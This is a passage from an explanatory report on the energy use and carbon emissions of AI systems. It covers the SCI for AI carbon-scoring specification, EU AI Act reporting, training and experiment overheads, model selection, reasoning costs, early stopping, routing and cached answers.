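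Two worked examples in the Foundation's 2026 paper show how such a rule might have worked. In one, a training run emits about 60.4 tonnes. In the other, an inference service processes 500 million tokens a day at 1.21 grams per 1,000. If that service used that model for a year, training would add 0.33 grams per 1,000 tokens. If it used the model for two years, training would add 0.17. (The examples are good only for showing the method. The energy in both works out at 25 kilowatts or more per server, whereas Wiesner and colleagues give the rated maximum of an eight-H100 server as 10.2. With a realistic number of servers for the same electricity, the embodied share would be more than twice the 0.7 per cent that the Foundation's figures imply.)

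In the ratified version, training counts only towards the provider score. The Foundation reasons that builders and operators should each answer for the emissions they can influence. As a result, a company that picks a model with a small training footprint gets no credit in its consumer score. It also cannot add the two scores, because SCI permits addition only in a common unit. The consumer score is in grams per token processed, while the provider score is in grams per FLOP, training token or parameter. Anyone who knows a model's parameter count can multiply it by a per-parameter score to get the total, but developers of the leading closed models generally keep that count secret.

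There is still a good argument for keeping training separate. *Amortizing AI Training Carbon Footprint*, a July 2026 paper from Amazon by Bashir, Grimaldi and colleagues, examines what it would take to spread training emissions over a model's requests. This requires a total for training emissions, which depends on what counts as training. BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, emitted 24.7 tonnes counting only the electricity its GPUs used for computing in the final run. Adding idle servers and shared infrastructure raises the figure to 39.3 tonnes, adding hardware manufacture raises it to 50.5, and adding earlier experiments and failed runs raises it to 123.8. For Moshi, a speech model from a new laboratory, the final run accounted for 4 per cent of the project's emissions.

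The number of requests is a bigger problem, because nobody knows it until the model retires. The language models that Bashir and colleagues list as withdrawn or replaced had lasted between 13 and 25 months. If a model is open, thousands of organisations may run copies its developer doesn't know about. The paper proposes starting with a cautious estimate, correcting it every quarter or year using actual usage, and making a final correction when the model retires.

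How much a consumer score misses by leaving training out depends mostly on how popular the model is. For a large model whose training took about 45,000 megawatt-hours, Bashir and colleagues calculate training's share of the emissions per request:

| What counts as training | 10 million requests a day | 100 million | 2.5 billion | 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run only | 94% | 63% | 6% | 2% |
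| Research and failed runs as well | 99% | 89% | 25% | 8% |

The Green Software Foundation's *Measure AI's Carbon Footprint with Purpose* states that the early stages of an AI system often emit far more carbon than inference. By these figures, that is true for a large model with few users but not for one that handles billions of requests a day. A consumer score is therefore a fair guide to the emissions of a heavily used chatbot, but a poor one for a large model that a single company trains for its own staff.

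*Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* instead includes training in its figure per million tokens. In its example of a company that spends $100,000 a year on a leading model, training makes up 32 to 56 per cent of the footprint. The range comes from different assumptions about how many tokens the model will process in its lifetime, a number that no developer of a leading model discloses. A separate training score avoids that guess, but it would be more useful if providers also had to publish the total.

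### Limits that the Foundation admits

The Green Software Foundation's 2026 paper lists several limitations of SCI for AI, including that manufacturers rarely publish the embodied emissions of their hardware and that estimates vary widely. The missing data matter most to companies that have already moved to clean electricity. If the true figure for the server in the worked example were 10,000 kg instead of 5,000, the score would rise by 4 per cent on a grid emitting 350 grams per kilowatt-hour and by 43 per cent on one emitting 20.

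Analysts also disagree about whether the carbon intensity term, I, should be the grid's average intensity or its marginal intensity, which is that of the power plants that respond to extra demand. ISO (2024) has a clause headed "Location-based marginal carbon intensity", while the Foundation's current text accepts either. Units and boundaries may still change, so early adopters may have to recalculate their scores.

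Companies calculate their own scores, and nobody has to check them. At the workshops, the Green Software Foundation set the test that two teams independently applying the standard to the same system should get comparable figures. The fivefold range for BLOOM suggests this will be difficult. Bashir and colleagues say that SCI for AI still lets whoever applies it choose the boundary, despite the Foundation's list of stages. *Beyond Counting Carbon* recalculated a published case study using the principles of established frameworks and also found that the result changed a great deal with the method.

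Use of the specification has barely begun. The Green Software Foundation's *SCI for AI Bootcamp* describes a course in which teams from Amadeus, AVEVA, Schneider Electric and Siemens each applied it to one AI system from June to September 2026. One team, whose software ran on someone else's hardware, knew how much data passed through the system but not how much power the system used. The team could not establish whether the software provider or the hardware owner should supply the power figure.

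SCI for AI is not yet an ISO standard. The Green Software Foundation calls its methodology "ISO-standardized" in its paper, but only the original SCI is an ISO standard. The Foundation had planned to submit the AI version to ISO in the second quarter of 2026, but in its account of the course, written late that summer, it still expected to do so "later this year".

### Energy or carbon: the EU AI Act

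The one firm environmental duty in the European Union's AI Act is that providers of general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, must document each model's "known or estimated energy consumption". The AI Office, which supervises these models for the European Commission, can demand the documents at any time, and providers that don't comply risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover. The Act's code of practice asks for the energy used in training and, where applicable, in inference. It also excuses providers that lack critical information from their computing or hardware supplier, and the Green Software Foundation thinks this loophole could undermine the duty.

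The Green Software Foundation considers the Act's energy-reporting duty too narrow. By its figures, a training run of 1,000 megawatt-hours causes about 20 tonnes of emissions in Sweden, 350 in Germany and 700 in Poland, a difference that energy figures alone don't show. The Act also does not cover embodied emissions, set a method of measurement or require providers to publish anything. Open-source models have lighter obligations unless the EU classes them as a systemic risk. SCI for AI covers carbon and hardware, uses standard units and encourages publication.

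The Foundation also gives the case for the EU's approach. Kilowatt-hours are easier to measure and verify than carbon, and they are comparable across countries, whatever fuel the local power stations burn. Saving electricity has benefits apart from carbon, because it lowers costs and reduces strain on the grid. If companies had to report carbon, regulators would also have to decide which carbon-intensity data companies may use and how often to update it. Companies that adopt SCI for AI now may have to report twice, and the EU may later choose a different method.

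The point about verification is weaker than it sounds because the Act doesn't specify which electricity to count. According to Bashir and colleagues, GPU computing accounted for 54.5 per cent of the electricity the whole system used during BLOOM's training, idle servers for 32 per cent and shared infrastructure for 13.5 per cent. Two honest providers could therefore report figures for the same run that differ by nearly a factor of two.

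The argument about comparison is stronger, because an SCI score alone can't tell a buyer which of two models is more efficient. In the worked example, the score fell to a tenth when the server moved to a cleaner grid, with no change in the model, the chips or the code. Bashir and colleagues and *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* both recommend publishing electricity use alongside carbon. This takes a company almost no extra work, because it already needs the electricity figure, E, to calculate the score. The carbon score is still needed, since electricity use alone is not enough to judge climate impact. The Foundation's reporting template has fields for both.

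The documentation duty took effect on 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission must also ask the European standards bodies for standards on AI's energy and resource use, and report on progress by 2 August 2028. If voluntary measures have not worked by then, it may propose binding ones. The Green Software Foundation hopes SCI for AI will influence these standards but calls this speculative. The Foundation gave these dates in February 2026, and its later article, *SCI for AI*, warns that the EU is still revising the Act's provisions and timetable.

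## Which development practices carry over to building AI models?

The provider score in SCI for AI covers the work that goes into a model before anyone uses it. Developers can avoid most of that work by starting from a model that already exists. Programmers have always reused code, mainly to save time, but reusing a model also saves the electricity another training run would take.

### Reusing a trained model

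Training repeats one calculation many times. The model reads some text and predicts each next token, which takes about two operations per weight. The computer then works back through the layers to find how much each contributed to the error (two more operations), and calculates how to change each weight (another two). The total is roughly

operations = 6 × weights × tokens

Pre-training, the first and longest stage, processes trillions of tokens. Fine-tuning starts from the pre-trained weights and trains on new examples, often only millions or billions of tokens, so it needs a small fraction of the computation even if it changes every weight.

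Fine-tuning only part of a model saves more. If developers freeze the original weights and train small additions spread through the layers, the computer can skip the last of the three calculations for the frozen weights, saving up to a third of the arithmetic. If they train only the final layers, the backward pass can stop after those layers, and the saving approaches two-thirds. The job also fits on fewer accelerators, because common training methods store several extra numbers per weight only for the weights they change.

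*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports the energy used to build the open Olmo 3 models from the Allen Institute for AI. The researchers measured the power of the GPUs and added fixed overheads for other equipment and cooling. The base model with 32 billion weights took 1,515 megawatt-hours. Turning it into a version that follows instructions took another 5.7 megawatt-hours, less than 0.4 per cent as much.

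The reasoning version needed 98 megawatt-hours on top of the base, 17 times as much as the instruction version, because it was trained with reinforcement learning. In this method, the model writes many attempts at a problem and training favours the successful ones. The attempts averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and writing them took 87 per cent of that extra energy. Meanwhile, the GPUs that updated the weights were idle about three-quarters of the time. Much of this training is inference, so methods for serving models efficiently apply to it too.

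The Green Software Foundation warns that fine-tuning a large model can take as much computing as training one from scratch. Fine-tuning Olmo 3 took far less, although these figures cover only the final runs. In each stage after pre-training, more than 91 per cent of the computing went into experiments. If that share also held for the instruction version alone, developing it used over 60 megawatt-hours, still only about 4 per cent of the energy used in the base model's final run. *Innovating for Tomorrow* (Cruz, Franch and Martínez-Fernández, 2025) cites preliminary research in which reuse cut energy use by a factor of 15, so the saving varies with the task.

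### Experiments, failed runs and retraining

Ordinary software projects waste electricity when a server rebuilds and retests code that nobody has changed. The AI counterpart, the repeated work around a model, is far larger. For Olmo 3, Morrison and colleagues counted 8.34 million GPU-hours, of which experiments and failed runs took 82 per cent. In their earlier paper, *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025), the share was about half. They attribute the rise to the growing number of training stages, each with its own settings to try out. They also cite an estimate by Denain and Wu of the research group Epoch AI that final runs account for only 10 to 23 per cent of spending on research computing at three major AI companies.

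Not all of this is waste. Rebuilding unchanged code on a server produces a result already known, but developers have to train a model to find out whether its design works. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) draws on the logs of 3,534 training runs behind Moshi, the speech model from the French laboratory Kyutai. Design and tuning took 71 per cent of the computing. Another 11 per cent went mainly into ablations, runs that remove or change one component to see what it contributes. Debugging and failed runs, the closest to waste, took almost 14 per cent.

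The largest 13 per cent of Moshi's runs used 89 per cent of the computing. Although 1,472 runs failed, only four of those used more than a GPU-year (one GPU working for a year), so the number of runs is a poor guide to possible savings. Limiting small trials therefore saves little, and developers gain more by using them to catch mistakes before a long run starts. They could also evaluate the model less often during training, since periodic evaluation took 7 per cent of Moshi's computing, not counting the simpler checks that show whether training is going well.

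Reusing a design also reduces the experiments needed, so the final training run takes a larger share of the total computing. For Moshi's text model, which had a standard design, that share was 15.5 per cent. For the main speech model, which was new, the final runs took between 0.9 and 3.9 per cent, depending on the stage. When Kyutai then adapted the speech model to generate training data, the share rose to between 8 and 11 per cent because the main design questions were already settled.

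Hyperparameter search means training a model with different settings, such as how far each step changes the weights, to find which work best. Five values for each of three settings make 125 combinations. A team could try them all on a twentieth of the data, then repeat the best five on the full set. Cruz and colleagues report that energy use falls roughly in proportion to the data, so this search would use about as much energy as 11 full runs instead of 125. The method works only if the settings that do well on the small sample also do well on the full set.

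Many companies also retrain a finished model on a schedule to keep up with new data. Moving from nightly to weekly retraining eliminates six of every seven runs. A better rule is to retrain when accuracy on recent data falls below a set level, since a fixed schedule is a poor guide to whether a model is out of date. Companies can also usually delay these jobs until cleaner electricity is available. There is little evidence on how much they could save in practice. *From Cradle to Cloud* (2026), a review of the field, lists adapting models after training among the stages that researchers have largely neglected.

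### Programming languages, file formats and frameworks

The Green Software Foundation's *Use compiled languages* recommends writing in languages such as Go, Rust or Java where possible. A compiler translates a program once, before it runs, while an interpreter for a language such as Python translates the program as it runs. According to ENERGY STAR's *How to Go Green with Your Code*, many interpreted languages can use over four times as much energy as compiled ones for the same task.

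Most AI developers write in Python, but Python itself does little of the arithmetic. A line of Python that multiplies two large matrices calls a compiled routine that runs on the accelerator. Emami, Weigell and colleagues (2026), in *Green Code or Costly Code?*, ran 11 language models on their own server and found that the GPUs used 69 to 82 per cent of the energy and the CPUs 16 to 29 per cent. If all the CPU energy went into interpreted Python, and a compiled language cut it to a quarter, the total would fall by 12 to 22 per cent. The real saving would be much smaller, since the CPUs also run compiled code and draw power while idle.

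The language matters more when slow Python leaves an accelerator idle, for example while the CPU decodes images for the next training step. Profiling will show this, and the usual remedy is to move only the slow operation into a compiled library.

File formats also matter less here than in ordinary data processing. The largest training set in Morrison and colleagues' earlier paper had 5.6 trillion tokens, or about 22 terabytes at four bytes each, which fits on two large hard disks. At 10 watts each, the disks would use about 175 kilowatt-hours a year, compared with 1.5 million for the Olmo 3 base model. Even a storage system using 100 times as much electricity would add little more than 1 per cent. A better format is still worth having for video, or wherever loading data delays the accelerators.

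Machine-learning frameworks, the libraries that connect a developer's Python to the accelerator, make more difference. Emami and colleagues summarise a comparison by Georgiou and colleagues, who trained and ran six models in both PyTorch and TensorFlow with matching settings. Energy use or running time differed significantly in 94 per cent of the comparisons, with similar accuracy, but neither framework was better for every task. (A statistically significant difference can still be small.)

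In its older advice on frameworks, the Green Software Foundation cites that study but adds that frameworks built on languages like C and C++ are typically more efficient. This doesn't help anyone choose between PyTorch and TensorFlow, because both have C++ at their core. The foundation's revised advice, to test frameworks on the actual workload, fits the evidence much better.

### When does inference overtake training?

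These practices matter more for models that handle fewer requests, because development then accounts for a larger share of the model's lifetime energy. The Green Software Foundation's claim that the early stages outweigh inference holds for large models with few users but not for the most popular ones. *Toward Sustainable Generative AI* (Kim, Yoo and Chung, 2025) cites estimates that inference may account for more than 90 per cent of the computing for language models, but notes that companies do not systematically disclose the data needed to check them.

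Inference overtakes training after

requests = training energy / energy per request

Bashir and colleagues assume that training a large model takes 45,000 megawatt-hours, and Google reported 0.24 watt-hours for a median Gemini prompt. With those figures, answering requests would match the energy used for training after about 188 billion requests. If Olmo 3 is a fair guide, counting experiments and failed runs makes the training energy roughly five times as large, which raises the number of requests to about 940 billion.

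| Requests a day | Time to break even, final run only | With experiments and failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 51 years | 257 years |
| 100 million | 5 years | 26 years |
| 2.5 billion | 75 days | about a year |
| 10 billion | 19 days | 94 days |

Language models typically stay in service for one to two years. At 100 million requests a day, a model would go out of service before inference had used as much energy as training, but at 2.5 billion a day, inference would exceed even the wider total within that time. If the average request used ten times as much energy, as long answers and multi-step agents easily can, the times in the table would fall to a tenth.

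Using more energy to train a heavily used model can be worthwhile if it reduces the energy needed for each request. At 2.5 billion requests a day for 18 months, inference would use about 329,000 megawatt-hours. Cutting the energy per request by 1 per cent would save about 3,300 megawatt-hours, or 7 per cent of the energy used in the final training run.

A company that fine-tunes an existing model reaches break-even much sooner, if it counts only the energy it adds. Fine-tuning Olmo 3's instruction version took 5.7 megawatt-hours, as much energy as about 24 million requests at 0.24 watt-hours each. Inference uses that much in eight months at 100,000 requests a day, but would take 65 years at 1,000 a day, so a company with that little traffic should look first at how often it retrains.

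### Code written by AI

AI models now write a lot of ordinary software, and the usual green advice applies fully to it. The energy that coding agents use while writing it is a separate issue. Most studies compare model-written programs with human solutions to short puzzles from LeetCode, a site where programmers practise for job interviews. In 2025 Islam and colleagues tested 20 models on 878 of these puzzles. The best model's code used 1.17 times as much energy as the human solutions, and in the worst cases model-written code used about 450 times as much.

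Asking a model to improve its own code can reduce the energy that code uses, but usually not to the level of human-written code. Emami and colleagues gave 11 open models 1,000 puzzles each, with five rounds of revision based on measurements of running time and memory. They tested each model in four settings, for a total of 44 combinations. In 34 of these, the revised code used less energy than the first attempt. In 38, it still used 6 to 638 per cent more energy than the human solution.

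The other six saved at most 0.06 joules per run. A program would typically have to run about 210,000 times before the total saving matched the energy used to write and revise it. In three of the six, the model solved fewer than 13 per cent of the puzzles.

These results need some care because the human solutions were among the most popular on the site, so they are better than most programmers' code. The 638 per cent figure is also hard to reconcile with the running times. The same model's code ran about 5 per cent faster than the human version, so it would have had to draw nearly eight times the power. Revising a very inefficient program can quickly save more energy than the revision uses. Emami and colleagues cite a program that fell from 318 joules per run to 2.6, making up for the energy used to revise it within 100 runs.

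Prompting can make the code that some models write more energy-efficient. In *Improving the Energy-Efficiency of the Code Generated by LLMs through Effective Prompting*, Rekhi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) screened 21 prompts and tried the best eight on ten models. The most successful prompt cut the energy use of Python programs by 25 per cent overall, and another cut the energy use of C++ programs by 17 per cent. But when they simply asked GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, to make its Python more energy-efficient, the new code used 74 per cent more energy.

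The averages overstate how much the method helps most models. In C++, IBM's small Granite model improved by up to 57 per cent, and no other model improved by more than about 6 per cent. GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.8 Flash changed by less than 2 per cent with any prompt. The prompt that did best in the screening saved 49 per cent on 59 puzzles and three models, but 20 per cent in the larger Python test. *Energy-Efficient Code Generation Using Large Language Models* (Ali, Danish and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the wider literature and also found no prompting strategy that helps consistently.

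Rekhi and colleagues measured the energy used to run the code but not to write it, and their prompts needed many more tokens than the plain prompt. A developer therefore gains most by measuring the few programs that run constantly and asking for improvements to those. For a script that will run ten times, the longer prompt probably uses more energy than it saves.

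## How much energy do smaller models and shorter answers save?

The oldest advice in green software is to do less work. With AI, that means first asking whether a task needs a language model.

### Does the task need a language model?

Public authorities often have to sort letters by topic to get each one to the right department. Zschache and Hartwig (2025), in *Comparing energy consumption and accuracy in text classification inference*, tested this kind of sorting at the German Environment Agency with 378 statements from the public about where to store nuclear waste. They trained simple classifiers on half of the statements, then had the classifiers and 11 language models sort the other half into 14 categories. They repeated this with ten different splits and ran the same test on four public datasets.

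| Texts to sort | Best simple classifier | Most accurate language model |
|---|---|---|
| 189 statements on nuclear waste | 57% correct, 0.12 Wh | 51% correct, 49 Wh |
| 200 news items, by topic | 83%, 0.002 Wh | 88%, 34 Wh |
| 200 Yelp reviews, by star rating | 43%, 0.04 Wh | 68%, 38 Wh |
| 200 film reviews, good or bad | 79%, 0.01 Wh | 91%, 8 Wh |
| 200 short messages, by emotion | 59%, under 0.01 Wh | 61%, 670 Wh |

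(Three language models tied on the film reviews, and the table shows the one that used the least energy.)

On the nuclear waste statements, the classifier was more accurate and used about a four-hundredth of the energy. It had the advantage of training on 189 labelled examples, while the language models had seen none. On the public datasets, the language models may have had an advantage, because their training text could have included the answers. The energy figures for the classifiers are rough, because the measuring tool read the power every 15 seconds and the classifiers finished in less than two.

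The ratios are very large, but the amounts of energy can still be small. Sorting Yelp reviews with the language model took about 0.19 watt-hours each, so a company with 1,000 reviews a day would use about 70 kilowatt-hours a year. That is probably worth it for 25 percentage points of accuracy. Two extra points on the emotion dataset are harder to justify, especially since another language model came within one point of the best and used only 9 watt-hours.

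### How much does model size matter?

A dense model uses all its weights for every token. A mixture-of-experts model replaces part of each layer with many small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The name Qwen 3 30B-A3B, for example, means that the model has 30 billion weights, of which 3 billion are active for any one token.

Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do the Joules Go?*, measured 46 models, including five from the Qwen 3 family, on NVIDIA's H100 and B200 GPUs. The dense Qwen 3 32B model used 3.56 times as much energy per token as 30B-A3B, much less than the tenfold difference in active weights. The largest Qwen 3 model, 235B-A22B, used more energy than the dense 32B model despite having fewer active weights, because it needs several GPUs to hold all its weights.

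Part of the explanation is that servers process many requests together. Each layer of Qwen 3 30B-A3B has 128 experts, and a token uses eight of them, or 6 per cent. But different tokens use different experts, and the GPU has to read every expert that any token in the batch uses. In *Direct GPU Energy Measurements of Batch-Level Sharing*, Pina and De Silva (2026) found that a batch of 16 tokens used 39 per cent of the experts and a batch of 64 used 60 per cent. The larger batch still used less energy per token (1.5 joules against 3.8), but the saving from inactive experts shrinks as the batch grows. When Pina and De Silva steered tokens towards experts that the rest of the batch already used, energy per token fell by another 12 to 18 per cent, with little change in the model's output.

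Mixture-of-experts models can also use energy inefficiently on small devices. *Does Mixture-of-Experts Actually Help Inference on Consumer and Edge Hardware?* (2026) compares two models on a Jetson, NVIDIA's small computer for robots and similar devices. OLMoE, with 1.3 billion active weights out of 6.9 billion, used about 2.1 times as much energy per token as a dense Llama model with 1 billion weights. It drew less power but took much longer. The paper concludes that energy use on such devices follows the total number of weights. But OLMoE has nearly seven times as many total weights as the Llama model and about 1.3 times as many active weights, so neither count predicts the energy difference well.

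### Comparing 86 open models

Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, measured both quality and energy for 86 models whose weights anyone can download. The models range from 0.8 billion to 400 billion weights, and half are mixtures of experts. Counting reasoning modes separately gave 134 configurations, which Yang and Armour ran on seven benchmarks covering following instructions, general knowledge, science, mathematics, programming and the use of other software. The hardware ranged from a desktop graphics card to a server with eight H100s. They kept each machine full of requests and compared only the accelerators' energy use, so the figures leave out idle time, cooling and the CPU.

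The main comparison covered 82 configurations, sorted into three groups by the memory they need. A configuration counted as efficient if no other in its group could match its score with less energy. Only 21 qualified. The others typically used 2.6 to 4.8 times as much energy as an alternative that scored at least as well. In the most extreme case, IBM's Granite 4.2 30B with reasoning on scored 77.6 and used 1,307 watt-hours for a typical benchmark, while Google's Gemma 4 26B-A4B with reasoning off scored 79.5 and used 49 watt-hours.

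Many developers could therefore save energy without losing quality, provided that the benchmarks resemble their work. Model size is a poor guide to efficiency, because the number of active weights was only weakly related to energy use. Picking the newest model does not help much either, since energy per point of score showed no clear trend with release date. The number of tokens a model generated was a better guide, but ranking models by tokens still put 18 to 24 per cent of pairs in the wrong order. Two Gemma models without reasoning generated almost the same number of tokens, yet their energy use differed by a factor of 23.

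Yang and Armour argue that energy per token depends on more than the model, and their measurements support this. When they sent requests to an eight-GPU server one at a time, seven configurations used on average 6.6 times as much energy per token as they did on a full server. Storing weights in 8 bits instead of 16 cut energy by about a quarter, with almost no change in score. The same configuration used between 0.5 and 2.2 times as much energy on other machines as on the reference GPU. Uptime Intelligence's *Interactive AI token energy and carbon tool* (2026) similarly points out that companies' own servers are often idle for long periods, while published figures tend to come from busy ones.

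The models ranked in almost the same order on all four machines that ran the same set. A developer can therefore use a published comparison to choose between models, but not to estimate their own energy use by multiplying the published joules per token by their traffic.

### Energy per correct answer

A small model can lose its advantage by writing more or by failing more often. Energy per correct answer takes account of both:

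energy per correct answer = energy per attempt / share of attempts that are correct

Solovyeva and Castor tested ten small models on five kinds of task. Three used the same 164 programming problems, presented alone, with two worked examples, or with an instruction to reason step by step. The other two used 50 multiple-choice questions about long pieces of code, with or without an explanation of the answer. They ran each of the 50 combinations of model and task only once, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

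| Prompt | Model | Tokens written | Energy per attempt | Correct | Energy per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | Qwen3-4B | 1,819 | 9,853 J | 76% | 12,964 J |
| Step by step | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 107 | 576 J | 74% | 778 J |
| Step by step | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 82 | 334 J | 69% | 484 J |
| Two examples | Phi4-4B | 99 | 431 J | 54% | 798 J |
| Two examples | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 97 | 541 J | 69% | 784 J |

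Qwen3-4B used 17 times as much energy per correct answer as the 7B model because it wrote 17 times as many tokens. Both used about 5.4 joules per token. Phi4-4B wrote about as much as the 7B model and used 20 per cent less energy per attempt, but it failed more often, so it saved no energy per correct answer. When Phi4-4B was given the problems without examples, it solved 75 per cent of them and used 747 joules per correct answer, compared with 833 for the 7B model. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B also used much less energy per correct answer than the 7B model.

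In general, a small model that uses a third of a larger model's energy has to get more than a third as many answers right to save energy. This assumes that somebody notices each failure and that another attempt has the same chance of success. In practice, a model that fails a problem once is likely to fail it again, so retries often use more energy than this estimate suggests.

The pattern also holds for larger models. On AI Energy Score, a public leaderboard hosted by the AI company Hugging Face, SmolLM3-3B used 12.8 watt-hours per query, while Phi-4-reasoning-plus, with 14 billion weights, used 9.5. Yang and Armour found 29 configurations that solved at least 80 per cent of problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for schools. These configurations used between 1.5 and 50 watt-hours per correct answer, partly because they ran on different hardware. The one that used the least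 energy ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which has 117 billion weights but activates only 5.1 billion of them for each token.

Energy per correct answer alone is a poor way to rank models, because it can favour a low-energy model that is usually wrong. A model that uses 100 joules per answer and gets 20 per cent right uses 500 joules per correct answer, while one that uses 500 joules per answer and gets 90 per cent right uses 556. Yang and Armour therefore treat score and energy separately. A developer can do the same by setting a minimum accuracy and comparing energy only among the models that reach it.

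### Long prompts and needless text

A long prompt increases the energy needed to generate each token of the answer, by an amount that depends on the model. When prompts grew from about 150 tokens to between 4,000 and 5,500, Solovyeva and Castor found that decoding energy per token rose by between 1.3 per cent, in Phi4-4B, and 51.8 per cent, in CodeLlama-7B, which, like Llama 2, has a large KV cache. Energy per token also rises as the answer gets longer, and by the end of a 2,000-token answer, a token could take 20 per cent more energy than at the beginning.

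Three of the ten models kept writing after they had solved the problem. They added test cases, usage examples, alternative solutions or blank space, often until they reached the token limit. Solovyeva and Castor call this babbling, and they wrote a program to stop it. After each line, the program checks whether the code so far runs. If it does, the program tries it on the problem's test cases and stops the model as soon as the code passes them all.

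| Model | Token limit | Energy per answer, before and after | Change | Correct, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 300 | 1,075 → 1,138 J | +6% | 34% → 32% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 300 | 1,562 → 483 J | −69% | 61% → 63% |
| Qwen3-4B | 300 | 1,508 → 840 J | −44% | 40% → 38% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 1,000 | 3,379 → 1,301 J | −62% | 33% → 32% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 1,000 | 5,338 → 597 J | −89% | 59% → 63% |
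| Qwen3-4B | 1,000 | 4,616 → 1,116 J | −76% | 68% → 71% |

Stopping generation early saved between 44 and 89 per cent of the energy in five of the six cases, with no real loss of accuracy. In the sixth, the GPU used more energy waiting for the tests than it saved by generating less text. The measurements leave out the energy used by the CPU, which runs the tests.

The method needs test cases that exist before the code does. Solovyeva and Castor used the same tests to stop the model and to grade its code, so the model could hardly stop on a wrong answer. If a developer's own tests are incomplete, the model could stop on code that passes them but is still wrong. The method has no equivalent for a letter or a summary, because no program can tell when one is finished and correct.

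A lower token limit is simpler than early stopping, but it can cut off good answers. Raising the limit from 300 to 1,000 tokens increased Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 40 to 68 per cent. Without early stopping, it also raised the energy per correct answer from about 3,800 joules to 6,800. With early stopping, the higher limit used about 1,600 joules per correct answer, less than half as much as the 300-token limit alone.

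### What does reasoning cost?

A reasoning model generates intermediate steps before it answers. Many recent models let the user turn this on or off. Generating these extra tokens uses energy whether or not the user sees them.

Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, a Microsoft study that appeared in the journal *Joule* in 2026, estimated the cost by simulation. They drew 10,000 combinations of answer length, server power and PUE at random from realistic ranges, and took the servers' speed from NVIDIA's benchmarks. Then they calculated

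energy = PUE × server power × tokens written / tokens per second

For example, suppose a server draws 7 kilowatts, generates 2,300 tokens a second across all its users, and is in a data centre with a PUE of 1.2. A 300-token answer then uses about 1,100 joules, or 0.3 watt-hours.

For models with more than 200 billion weights, the median energy per request was 0.31 watt-hours for ordinary requests (median answer of 300 tokens) and 3.91 watt-hours for long reasoning requests (median of 5,000 tokens). If one request in ten were long, a service with a billion requests a day would use 1.7 gigawatt-hours a day instead of 0.7, and the long requests would account for about three-fifths of the total. Oviedo and colleagues project from published results that better models, serving methods and hardware would together cut the energy per request by a factor of 8 to 20.

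The simulation probably underestimates the energy used by long answers, because it assumes a server does not slow down after 4,000 tokens. Yang and Armour measured runs of up to 128,000 tokens and found that the last tokens took 2.0 to 4.9 times as much energy as the first. Long answers fill the GPU's memory with their KV caches, so the GPU can process fewer answers at once.

Chung and colleagues measured the same effect in Qwen 3 32B, which can run with or without reasoning. Solving problems with reasoning took 7,035 tokens on average, compared with 627 for conversation without it. Each token also took 2.1 times as much energy in problem solving, so an answer used 2,192 joules, 23 times the 95 joules used for a conversational answer.

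Other estimates of how much energy reasoning uses vary widely. Fortune (2025) reported a study by the AI Energy Score project in which reasoning models used 30 times as much energy on average as models without reasoning. Yang and Armour's average was 3.7 times. They compared the same model in both modes on the same problems, many of which need long answers even without reasoning. They also cut answers off at a fixed limit, which mostly affected the reasoning mode. Their figure is the better guide for a developer deciding whether to use reasoning on hard problems. For casual questions, the multiple is likely to be higher.

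The benefit of the extra energy depends on the model. Across 44 pairs in Yang and Armour's study, reasoning raised the score by a median of 4.5 points, but eight models scored lower with it. NVIDIA's Nemotron models gained about 20 points, while the median Qwen model lost slightly. Part of the Qwen loss came from the token limit, which cut short between 25 and 62 per cent of answers in the four Qwen configurations with the largest losses.

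Higher limits improved scores, but the energy used for each extra point varied widely between models. When Yang and Armour doubled the limit for the last time, each additional point on AIME took 1 watt-hour with Nemotron 3.5 Lightning and 239 watt-hours with GLM-5.3-Flash. DeepSeek-V4-Flash went from last of four models to first as the limit rose, so a comparison at one limit may not hold at another.

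For simple tasks, reasoning can use much more energy without improving accuracy. Zschache and Hartwig tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on the nuclear waste statements, and it got 48 per cent right using 49 watt-hours. A reasoning version of the same size got 46 per cent right using 702 watt-hours.

### Routing and stored answers

A developer can save energy by sending easy requests to a small model. Suppose the large model takes 0.31 watt-hours per request and the small one, Llama 3.1 70B, takes 0.09, the medians from Oviedo and colleagues. Sending 70 per cent of requests to the small model cuts the average to 0.16, about half what the large model uses alone. If the large model has to redo one in ten of the small model's answers because they are poor, the average rises to 0.18, still a saving of more than 40 per cent. Trying the small model first saves energy as long as it fails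 on fewer than about 70 per cent of requests.

Answer quality is therefore more likely than energy use to limit routing. A router has to judge a question's difficulty before any model answers it, and some hard questions look easy. The small model may then give a confident but wrong answer that doesn't trigger a second attempt. Oviedo and colleagues cite a router that kept 97 per cent of response quality at a half to a quarter of the cost. That is encouraging, but an average can hide failures concentrated among the hardest requests, and cost is not the same as energy. Developers should check quality separately for the requests that went to the small model.

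Switching reasoning on only when a request needs it is also a form of routing. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that models with such a switch can cut the energy per request to a fifth or less, because the answers are shorter.

Storing answers avoids running the model again when a question is repeated. Accepting only identical questions ensures that the stored answer fits, but few users phrase a question identically. Matching by meaning finds more repeats, though it can return an answer that doesn't fit. It usually relies on sentence embeddings, which use little energy. Zschache and Hartwig's classifier used about 0.0006 watt-hours per text, including the embedding. That is 0.2 per cent of a 0.31 watt-hour request, so the search would save as much energy as it uses if it found a usable answer once in 500 requests, not counting the energy used by the server that holds the stored answers.

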